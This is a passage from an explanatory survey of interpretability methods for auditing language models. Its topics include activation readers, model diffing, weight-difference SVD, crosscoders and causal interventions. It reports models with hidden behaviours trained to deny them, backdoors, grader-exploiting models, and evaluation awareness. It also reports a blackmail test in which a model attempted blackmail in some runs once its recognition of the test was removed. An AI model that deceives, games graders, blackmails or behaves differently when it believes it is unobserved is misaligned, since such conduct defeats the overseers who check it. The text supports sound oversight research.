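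That may be right, since such attributes would help Qwen predict the next word. But the verbaliser's training could also have made it better than Qwen at inferring an author's age from traces of the text, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model wouldn't have needed the descriptions.

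The broadest test so far found no benefit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviours from realistic conversations and measured how edits to the prompt affected them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An agent then had to predict which edits would matter. It predicted no better with oracles, autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than from the transcript alone, for either of the two models studied. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

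Several of the researchers had also worked on the two activation reader designs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The result concerns the causes of behaviour, which an activation reader might miss even if it describes the model's judgements correctly.

These tests suggest two controls. The overseer can give a capable language model the text up to the same token and ask it the same question, and can run the activation reader without an activation. A statement that appears in either control needs no information from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracle did at least as well without any activation on questions that Chinese models answer falsely for political reasons. A specific statement that appears only with the activation, recurs across tokens and agrees with a probe is a good lead, and the overseer can then test whether the model uses the information.

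### When the activation reader says nothing

An activation reader can fail to mention something for many ordinary reasons, such as being given the wrong layer or token, or having limited space. It can also miss particular subjects because it starts as a copy of the model it examines. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle trained on top of a model with a hidden word very rarely recovered that word, though oracles with a different starting point could do better. The copy seems to inherit the original model's tendency not to say the word.

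An activation reader can sometimes work even when its training starts from the suspect model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a model trained to exploit its graders' errors, and the descriptions still revealed what it was doing. But it is safer to train the reader on an earlier version of the model and apply it to the later one, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did with the secret-keeping models. This requires a version from before the trait appeared, which may not be available if the trait arose early in the original training.

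## Comparing a model with its earlier self

An earlier version of a model can help train an activation reader, and it can also help show what later training changed. An overseer can run both versions on the same text and subtract one result from the other, which removes most of what they have in common. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing.

Companies usually pretrain a model on a huge body of text and then post-train it to act as an assistant. Post-training uses much less computing power, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, point out that many worrying behaviours, such as flattery and cheating on graded tasks, emerge during post-training. An overseer can examine the differences between the model before and after post-training without first suspecting a particular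 behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this approach to version control in software, where a reviewer reads the changed lines instead of the whole program.

### The same prompt in two versions

Suppose a company trains its model further on users' ratings, and an overseer wants to know whether the new version processes the child's short story differently. For simplicity, each activation here has three numbers. At the last token of the story, the old version's activation is (6, 1, 0) and the new version's is (5.8, 1.1, 2), so the difference vector is (−0.2, 0.1, 2). The table shows each vector's scores against four words, computed as in the logit lens but without the rescaling.

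| Word | Direction | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| story | (1, 0, 0) | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| dragon | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 5.4 | 5.3 | −0.1 |
| young | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.26 | 1.66 |
| child | (0, 0, 1) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A lens applied to the new version alone ranks "story" and "dragon" first and "child" last. The same lens applied to the difference between the two versions ranks "child" first, because subtraction cancels what both versions represent about the story.

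Subtraction also works between two prompts in the same model. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the activation for "The cold dog was" from the one for "The hot dog was". From layer 8, the words nearest to the difference include "fried" and "crispy", though the logit lens lists almost no such words for either prompt alone.

### Average differences on unrelated text

An overseer who doesn't know which prompt to try can average the difference over many ordinary passages. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of pretraining text through both versions. At the middle layer, they calculated

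δ_j = (1/N) Σₙ [h_j^new(xₙ) − h_j^old(xₙ)]

for each of the first five token positions j, where xₙ is a passage and N is the number of passages. Differences peculiar to one passage tend to cancel, while anything that training added everywhere remains.

They read δ in three ways. They applied the logit lens to it. They also used Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating words and records the model's next word. Finally, they steered the new version by adding a multiple of δ to its activations and looked at what it wrote.

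They tried this on 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, all of them "model organisms", meaning models trained to have a known trait. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some gave harmful advice, and some were Taboo models with a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences, and its difference vector still gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

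An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. With the difference readings and five chances to question both versions, it identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the readings, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 chances. This standard was lenient, since naming the topic was enough for a model trained on false facts. The agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the readings and 1% without them.

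To find out why the traces were so clear, the researchers replaced the component of each of the new version's activations along δ with the old version's value. This made the new version worse at predicting its own training documents but, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict those documents better by giving cake-related words a higher probability in every context.

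### Crosscoders

A single average can't separate several changes from one another. A crosscoder tries to do so by extending the sparse autoencoder to two models. It computes one set of feature strengths f_j(x) for a text x and uses them to rebuild both activations, with a separate direction for each model:

ĥ_old(x) = b_old + Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^old

ĥ_new(x) = b_new + Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^new

A feature that matters only to the new version needs no direction in the old one, so the lengths of the two directions should reveal it. The measure that Jiralerspong and Bricken use is

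R_j = ‖d_j^new‖ / (‖d_j^new‖ + ‖d_j^old‖),

which is near 1 for a feature found only in the new version and near 0.5 for a shared one.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this measure can label shared features as new. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most were also in the base version.

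The cause was the crosscoder's penalty on active features, f_j(x) × (‖d_j^old‖ + ‖d_j^new‖). If a concept is weaker in the old version, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the concept's old direction to zero, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction error. The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept into two features. If the concept's directions have lengths 3 and 4, one shared feature has a penalty of 7f, and two separate features, one for each version, have the same total penalty, 3f + 4f. The crosscoder may therefore learn two features, and the overseer would see one concept disappear and an identical one appear.

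To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and find the multiple of it that best fits each version's activations:

β = the value that minimises Σᵢ ‖β f_j(xᵢ) d_j^new − h(xᵢ)‖²

The ratio β_old/β_new is near 0 if only the new version has the feature and near 1 if both versions have it equally. Researchers can distinguish splitting from shrinkage by calculating the same ratio for the reconstruction and for its error.

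The correction removes the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of texts. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of those places, and there is no longer a penalty pushing useful directions towards zero. With this change, most of the features that looked new really were new. One was active on questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Others responded to false claims by the user or to particular grounds for refusing.

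The corrected crosscoder still misses much of the difference between the two versions. Minder and colleagues added the part of the difference it reconstructed to the base version's activations and ran the result through the chat version's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap between the two versions' next-token probabilities over full responses. Adding the part it failed to reconstruct instead closed slightly more. An overseer who inspected every feature would therefore have no labels for much of what changed.

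Dumas and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, training an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the differences between the two versions' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A crosscoder has to describe everything both versions represent and tends to use its features for what they share.

Another remedy is to reserve some features for each model. In simulated data with known concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that this recovered more of the concepts specific to one model but usually raised more false alarms. They consider that trade-off right for safety work. Their method can also compare unrelated models, which helps when no earlier version is available. When they compared Qwen with Llama, they found a feature for Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. *Delta-Crosscoder*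 (2026), which also reserves features for differences, found the planted change in all ten model organisms tested, while the best older crosscoder found it in six.

### The main directions of the weight difference

All these methods depend on the text the overseer runs through the models. The weights can be compared without any text. For each weight matrix, the overseer subtracts the old version from the new and splits the result with a singular value decomposition:

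ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each term responds to one input pattern, v, and writes one direction, u, with strength σ. The stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², indicates how many terms matter. For strengths of 10, 3 and 1 it is 1.1, because a single term accounts for most of the sum.

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* applies this to the 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for *AuditBench*, each of which has one hidden behaviour and was trained further to deny it. Most of the matrices examined had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The post's hypothesis is that the largest term holds the behaviour and the smaller ones hold the denial. It therefore keeps only σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ in every matrix and uses 15 prompts to ask the resulting model about itself. GPT-5, again the investigator, reads the answers and makes ten guesses, and one correct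 guess counts as success.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Before the truncation, the most specific flaw it reported was hedging too much. After the truncation, it reported that it might be too agreeable with people who had certain professional affiliations.

Success rates were 85 to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18 to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. The truncated model has to describe its own behaviour, and only the documents teach it a description. Before being trained to deny their behaviour, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%. The method may therefore mostly undo the denial, which helps only if the model could describe its behaviour before that training. The *AuditBench* models also suit the method because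 they were trained with LoRA, a technique that permits only weight changes with few terms.

The method did much worse on a model trained on 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward. Keeping one term revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three terms revealed three beliefs.

A monitor can also use the weight difference to flag unusual activations. *Watch the Weights* (2025) measures how closely new activations align with the main directions of the difference and flags values outside the range seen on ordinary prompts. It tested five models with backdoors, which are behaviours triggered by a hidden phrase, and detected them perfectly. When it used the new version's weights without subtracting the old ones, it still caught every trigger prompt in two models, but in two others it flagged fewer than 7% of them, below its false-alarm rate of about 10%. This is good evidence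 that the method's accuracy depends heavily on having the earlier model for comparison. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the directions into words, using the Jacobian lens among other methods.

### Contrasting next-token probabilities

An overseer without access to weights or activations can compare the two versions' outputs more closely than by reading them. Contrastive decoding writes text with whatever the new version favours more than the old one. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, score each possible next token by

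(1 + β) log p_new − β log p_old,

and allow only tokens whose p_new is at least a fraction α of the most likely token's. With β = 1, the score orders tokens by p_new²/p_old. Suppose "weather" has a probability of 0.40 in the new version and 0.45 in the old, while "cake" has 0.08 and 0.002. Then "weather" scores about 0.36 and "cake" scores 3.2, so "cake" wins. A garbled token that rose from 0.0000001 to 0.001 would score 10, but with α = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.04 and excludes it.

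The method started from an empty prompt or a single vague word such as "The", without the usual conversation format. In 16 of 20 combinations of model and false facts, it recovered several exact details, such as drug names and vote counts. Activation differences mostly revealed only the topic. A comparison can also recover accidental features of the training data. The method kept producing a Dr Elena Rodriguez, an expert on subjects as different as cakes and Roman concrete, because the model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across subjects.

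*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model without generating text. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary passages, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between versions, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. On the open replication of the model with 52 false beliefs, the frequent tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", because the model believed that graders favour recipes containing it. On Spanish text, the frequent tokens included words for colours, which matched another belief. Kocher and colleagues could compare the tokens with a list of the beliefs. An auditor without that list would have a good lead in "chocolate" but would still have to work out the belief.

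*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), a more formal counterpart to *SVD on Weight Differences*, tested truncation and contrastive decoding on the *AuditBench* models. Truncation again did well on models trained on documents and stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations. Contrastive decoding matched truncation, and also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

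That makes the output method more practical for many hidden behaviours. But like any test on outputs, it can't detect surplus computation, which only a comparison of activations or weights could reveal.

### What post-training adds to the J-space

In most of these experiments, researchers look for a planted trait. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) instead examines ordinary post-training by applying the Jacobian lens to a production model and its base version.

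In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", well before the reply, the post-trained model's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it contained "safe". The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both models during the reply, but during the user's message they were more prominent in the post-trained model. The two models gave similar replies, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the change.

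Some of the reactions that post-training adds never appear in the output. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer so that it chose an option it had earlier rejected, for example on whether animal welfare matters more than cheap food. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the post-trained model's readout, and much less in the base model's. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given.

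In another test, both models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, but the concept still appeared in the readouts. The readouts also contained "damn" in 82% of trials with the post-trained model and 30% with the base model, and words beginning with "fail" in 93% and 17%, respectively. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model registers its own failure, but the words may be a response to the instruction itself.

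Comparing more than two versions of a model can show when a change arose. One model organism was trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finally had safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the readouts at the start of the reply. These words were almost absent in a version without any of this training. They were common after training on the documents alone, increased with reinforcement learning, and fell only partly with safety training.

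### What a comparison misses

Subtracting the earlier version's activations from the later version's removes anything both compute in the same way. A model probably learns in pretraining that Osaka is in Japan, so comparing it with its base version would not reveal the unstated step between "Osaka" and "Yen". The comparison would also miss a guess about a writer's age if both versions made it in the same way. If both activations in the worked example had a 3 in the last place, the difference there would be 0 and would add nothing to the score for "child", although both versions represented the child. A difference of 2 could also come from values of 3 and 5, which would mean that training had strengthened an existing judgement. Similarly, Minder and colleagues can't use crosscoders to tell a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

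Broad training causes the opposite problem, because it changes so much at once. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for the tokens where two models' predictions disagree most. Its examples of these differences include a preference for one kind of formula marker over another, and for headings over bold text. An important change could easily be hidden among thousands like these. The agents in *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* found real differences between a model with a secret behaviour and its base version, but missed the secret behaviour itself. The post attributes this failure to the way the model was made.

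Averaging doesn't solve this. In *Narrow Finetuning*, training in the style of ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace in the average differences. Even in the false-facts models, mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. The 91% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a commercial model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) treats readable activation differences as a sign that a test model is unrealistic.

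Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training recipe matters. They used seven recipes to give small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An investigator using activation oracles to read the differences identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in models that had learned it as part of a normal round of post-training. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four. So diluting the training data isn't enough to make a benchmark realistic, and a detection method that succeeds on one recipe may fail on another.

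A difference also shows only that training changed something, and the change may be inactive on the prompt in question. If the weight difference points to chocolate, the model may still compute nothing about chocolate while it translates the Portuguese letter. To find out, the overseer has to read its activations during the translation. Running the model on more text only partly solves the problem. As *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes, *Watch the Weights* acknowledges that it can detect only behaviours that occur in its calibration data, so a behaviour with a rare trigger can leave a mark in the weights and never appear in the activations the overseer collects.

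## Checking that the model really uses what was found

A probe, a lens or an activation reader can show that "Japan" or "this is a test" is present at some layer and token, but the output may not depend on that information. Attention carries information forward to many positions, including some where no later step needs it. In each setting where Merin could check, at least one position held a readable value that had no effect on the answer. To find out what the answer depends on, the overseer has to change the content during a run and see whether the output changes.

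### Three interventions

Steering adds a direction v to an activation h, ablation removes whatever part of h lies along v, and patching replaces h, or part of it, with the activation from another run:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v

patching: h′ = h_other

For h = (4, 1) and v = (3, 4), h·v is 16 and ‖v‖² is 25, so ablation subtracts 0.64 × (3, 4) and leaves (2.08, −1.56). A probe along v now scores 0.

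If ablation changes the output, the model probably needed the content at that location. A change after steering is weaker evidence, because strong steering can change the output even if the model wasn't using that content. Patching allows the most specific prediction. If the model uses the country, replacing it with another city's country should produce that country's capital, not just a different answer.

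*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a form of patching that exchanges two words. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant". The strengths of the two words in an activation are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and the patched activation is

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c).

The exchange swaps the two strengths, so 5 and 1 become 1 and 5, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the exchange changed its answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unstated step, the answer matching the swapped-in step became the model's top answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. The exchange also changed a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 originally completed a couplet with "coming fight", but after the researchers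 exchanged "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light", which shows that the planned rhyme had already influenced the word before it.

### Controls

An intervention can change the output just by damaging the model, so the overseer should repeat it with random directions of the same size. In one of Merin's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was about to write an intermediate digit. Replacing that digit's directions with those from another problem made the model write the other problem's digit in 61% of pairs, while replacing a random set of directions never did.

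Damage can also show up as a loss of fluency or of unrelated abilities. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, but the model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. This pattern fits the loss of an internal workspace better than general damage.

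Patching requires matched pairs of prompts, which differ only in the value being tested. If two sums differ in both numbers, a changed answer doesn't show which number mattered. The overseer also needs a positive control, usually a patch of the whole activation. If patching the whole activation at a position has no effect, the output doesn't depend on that position. Any effect from patching only a few directions there must then come through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

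A direction may also encode more than the concept it is named after. If the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", exchanging "spider" for "ant" might change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by exchanging either the intermediate words or the answers at different layers. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

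### When the model holds the same content twice

Suppose a model stores "Japan" at the city's token and a copy at a later token, and either is enough to produce "Yen". Ablating either copy alone doesn't change the answer, but ablating both does. An overseer who ablated them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the country.

Later layers can also rebuild what an intervention changed. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues split the direction of the intermediate concept into a part inside the J-space and a larger remainder. Swapping only the remainder still changed the answer to the predicted one 28% of the time. This fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space part at its original value, so most of the effect came from later layers writing the new concept into the J-space. An overseer who ablates a concept at one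 layer should likewise keep it out of later layers.

The filler experiments show how hard it is to interpret a partial replacement. *Reading Between the Dots* reports a test on 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to be added but not the fact to be recalled. The researchers copied the cache, the model's stored results for earlier tokens, from one question (the donor) into the run on the other, but only at the 100 filler dots. The donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. On 409 pairs of equation problems, it rose from rank 236 to rank 15. Yet the model gave the donor's answer for only 13% of the fact pairs and 6% of the equation pairs.

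The filler content may matter more than these low rates suggest, because the target's question is still in the prompt and the model can read it directly when it answers. In DeepSeek V3, filler reduces direct attention to the question at one middle layer from 15.8% to 3–4%, and the model can answer 54% of the fact questions without filler. The transplanted fact therefore competes with the original. When the model had answered the donor's question correctly and the target's incorrectly, the share of outright swaps on the fact questions rose to 22%.

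On the equations, the transplant changed the target's answer in 35% of cases, usually to a number other than the donor's answer. Damage from the transplant could explain those changes, but it wouldn't explain why the donor's answer in particular rose by more than 200 ranks.

A further test, on sums of two facts, checked whether the content affects the answer at the positions where the lens finds it. Transplanting the whole filler region raised the donor's answer by 70 ranks. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens most often found the first number raised it by 65 ranks, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12 and never produced a swap. This is a strong control because the less effective transplant changed more than three times as many positions.

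A null result can also mean that there was little to replace. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts such as France and China in 16 kinds of question, including ones about a country's capital, language and continent. The answer expected after the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

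Under Merin's rule, the model uses a value at a given location if replacing it there changes the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random replacement does, and the confidence interval for that difference is above zero. The model doesn't use the value there if the interval's upper end is below 2 points. Any other result is unclear, and the test doesn't count if the positive control fails.

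### Copied, mixed or computed

Even a successful patch may act through the inputs to a calculation rather than its result. Suppose a probe can read a + b from an activation. The activation might contain the sum itself, separate copies of a and b, or a general mixture of the two from which a probe could read a − b just as well. Merin's protocol tests these explanations with families of prompts that are identical except for the digits.

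To rule out copies, Merin trains the same linear probe on a plain list of the input digits. The probe on the activations has to beat that score. To rule out a general mixture, Merin uses twin problems that differ only in the operation, for example "gave her 30 more stickers" and "took 30 of her stickers". A computed value should change with the operation. Let D₊ be the share of variance in the activations that a + b explains minus the share that a − b explains, measured on the addition problems after removing the copies. D₋ is the reverse difference on the subtraction problems. Then

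I = (D₊ + D₋)/2,

and N is the average share that the correct value explains. The value passes if both differences are positive, I is reliably above zero, and I/N is at least 0.30. Merin chose this bar because the ratio never exceeded 0.19 in 420 sets of synthetic activations that contained mixtures but no computed value.

Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, solved problems of the form a ± b − c without writing the first result. On addition problems, a + b explained 0.006 of the variance and a − b explained 0.004. On subtraction problems, they explained 0.001 and 0.008. So D₊ is 0.002, D₋ is 0.007, I is 0.0045 and N is 0.007, which gives a ratio I/N of about 0.64. The first result passes the test, but it explains less than 1% of the variance, and the test can't distinguish a + b from the final answer with c added back. Replacing the first result's directions changed the answer in about 4% of pairs,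 compared with 0.3% for random directions, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the first result.

A value can pass the operation test even if the model doesn't use it. In small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, the value passed at every position where a probe could read it, including positions whose contents the model didn't use. Only replacing the value showed which positions the model used.

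The table shows how much separating a value from its inputs matters. In the arithmetic rows, Qwen2.5-7B solves problems such as "b = 2 + 3, a = 1 + b". Each figure is the share of prompt pairs in which the output changed to the other prompt's output. The output is the capital in the first two rows, the written b in the third, and the answer a in the last two.

| Where Merin made the replacement | Whole activation (%) | Intermediate value only (%) | Copied input only (%) |
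|---|---|---|---|
| Capital question, city's last token | 85 | 79 | 0 |
| Capital question, last token of the prompt | 0 | 0 | – |
| Arithmetic with written steps, end of the equation for b | 96 | 2 | 96 |
| Arithmetic without written steps, end of the equation for b | 86 | 1 | 83 |
| Arithmetic without written steps, token before the answer | 85 | 3 | 24 |

In the capital question, the model uses the country itself. At the end of the equation for b, nearly all of the effect comes from the copied digit. A cruder test that left the copied digit among b's directions changed the written b in 30% of pairs, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of an early result. The last two rows are less informative about b because removing the overlap with the inputs and the answer left only 35 to 54% of b's directions, too few for a reliable test.

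Merin avoided this problem by replacing everything at the five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer, at every layer at once. In pairs that shared an answer but differed in b, the model gave the answer implied by the other b in only 0.2 to 0.3% of cases. Replacing the token of an input digit produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90% of cases. The model therefore doesn't carry b as a separate value across those positions. It might still carry a finished answer, which this test can't detect because both problems in a pair have the same answer. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the other answer in 8% of cases, which counts as unclear.

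### Steering with an edited explanation

The descriptions from a natural language autoencoder can also supply directions for steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description of an activation and pass both versions through the reconstructor, AR. They then steer with the difference:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The researchers used this method on Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line was about a carrot and ended "had to grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model only at the line-break token. When the steering was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some endings were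 odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result is consistent with the model storing part of the plan at other tokens or layers, but the reconstructor may have rebuilt the plan imperfectly. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

Their second experiment, on the rule that rewards even numbers when the user asks for an odd one, avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without the rule and almost always an even one with it, and it never mentions the reward. The researchers took five descriptions of the activation at the end of the rule, replaced "reward" with "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting differences. Steering with this average at that token made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

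The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so this is better evidence that the model's choice depends on what it represents about the reward. The direction might still have made the model ignore the rule, without changing its representation of what the rule rewards. An overseer could distinguish these explanations by removing the user's preference for odd numbers and asking for any number. The model should then favour odd numbers if it represents even ones as penalised, but not if it is ignoring the rule.

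Causal evidence can also make a finding look less alarming. When Opus 4.6 silently corrected a rigged tool's answer from 492 to 491, some descriptions referred to deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. The graph indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on that result more than on the tool's. The references to deception appeared only at the misreported number, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

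### Removing a model's recognition of a test

In the blackmail test with the company emails, Gurnee and colleagues ablated 28 word directions from Sonnet 4.5, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation. The ablation reduced the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of the ordinary runs and in 13 of the 180 ablated runs (7%). In most of the other ablated runs, it still declined on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour.

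If the runs were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 and 13 about twice in 10,000 experiments. But any ablation of that size might have made the model less careful, regardless of what those words meant. gentic.news describes a replication of Anthropic's related steering method on the open model GLM-5, in which unrelated control vectors changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors for evaluation awareness did. A change in behaviour after such steering is therefore weak evidence about awareness unless unrelated vectors of the same size have a clearly smaller effect.

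Researchers can also test the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* does this with the model trained to write type hints only during tests. A steering vector made the model act during tests as it does in ordinary use. The researchers built the vector from the model as it was before this training, which matters because auditors of real models have no version with a labelled sign of awareness from which to build one.

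Anthropic has used such interventions to check its own safety tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the results from that model's system card, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests. Inhibiting evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic suggests that the model may therefore assist misuse more often in real use than in tests. A less worrying explanation, also given in the card, is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use. Mowshowitz thinks this should be easy to check. One way would be to inhibit the same representation during real attempts at misuse and see whether cooperation rises there too.

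In its June 2026 system cards, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests and grading, which the model didn't always put into words. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places its analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra covers a related sign, "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded.

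### Testing for surplus computation

Every test so far checks whether an intervention changes the output, but by definition, intervening on surplus computation never does. Suppose the overseer replaces Saturday with Tuesday inside the model while it translates the Portuguese letter, and the translation stays the same. The weekday may be surplus, the model may hold a second copy of it, or the replacement may have missed the directions that matter. The overseer needs other evidence to help decide between these possibilities.

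The overseer can check whether the replacement changes later activations more than a random change of the same size does. Gurnee and colleagues made a related measurement from the weights alone. They fed single directions into the part of the next layer that processes each token separately, and compared the size of its response with its response to random directions. In the middle layers, the response to the lens's word directions was about ten times as large. The response to the directions that individual neurons write was about the same as to random ones. A result in the J-space is therefore in a form that later layers respond to strongly. But that response may never reach the output, and it may differ when the rest of the activation is present.

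Another test is to ask the model for the result. A correct answer alone doesn't show that the result was stored, because the model could have calculated it after reading the question. A question at the end can't alter the activations at earlier tokens, so the overseer can replace Saturday with Tuesday in all of those activations and then ask for the weekday. If the model answers "Tuesday", its answer depends on content that was there before the question. If it answers "Saturday", it probably worked out the day again from the date or used a copy that the replacement missed.

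The mechanisms that let a model report a result may have very little effect on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best carry J-space content between tokens. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary documents, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads. But the model reported an injected concept only 9% of the time, down from 54%. A small effect on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that a mechanism would have little effect when the model is questioned.

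The overseer can also test whether the content has an effect in a new context. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often across four kinds of task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations, the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into it. But when they asked it to name a famous author in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Someone who had tested only the continuation might have classified "Spanish" as unused. For the letter, the overseer could transfer the activations that seem to hold the weekday into a prompt that asks for the following day, and check whether the answer matches. A match would show only that the model can use the content when someone inserts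 it, not that it ever does so on its own.

The computation isn't surplus if a successful report depends on the earlier result, or if that result has an effect in a new context, because the result then affects an output on some prompt. Failure on every test makes surplus computation more likely but can't prove it, since the result might still affect the output on another prompt. The idle values in Merin's experiments were spare copies rather than surplus computation, because in each setting the model used the same value at another position to produce its answer.

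## Estimating what a search has missed

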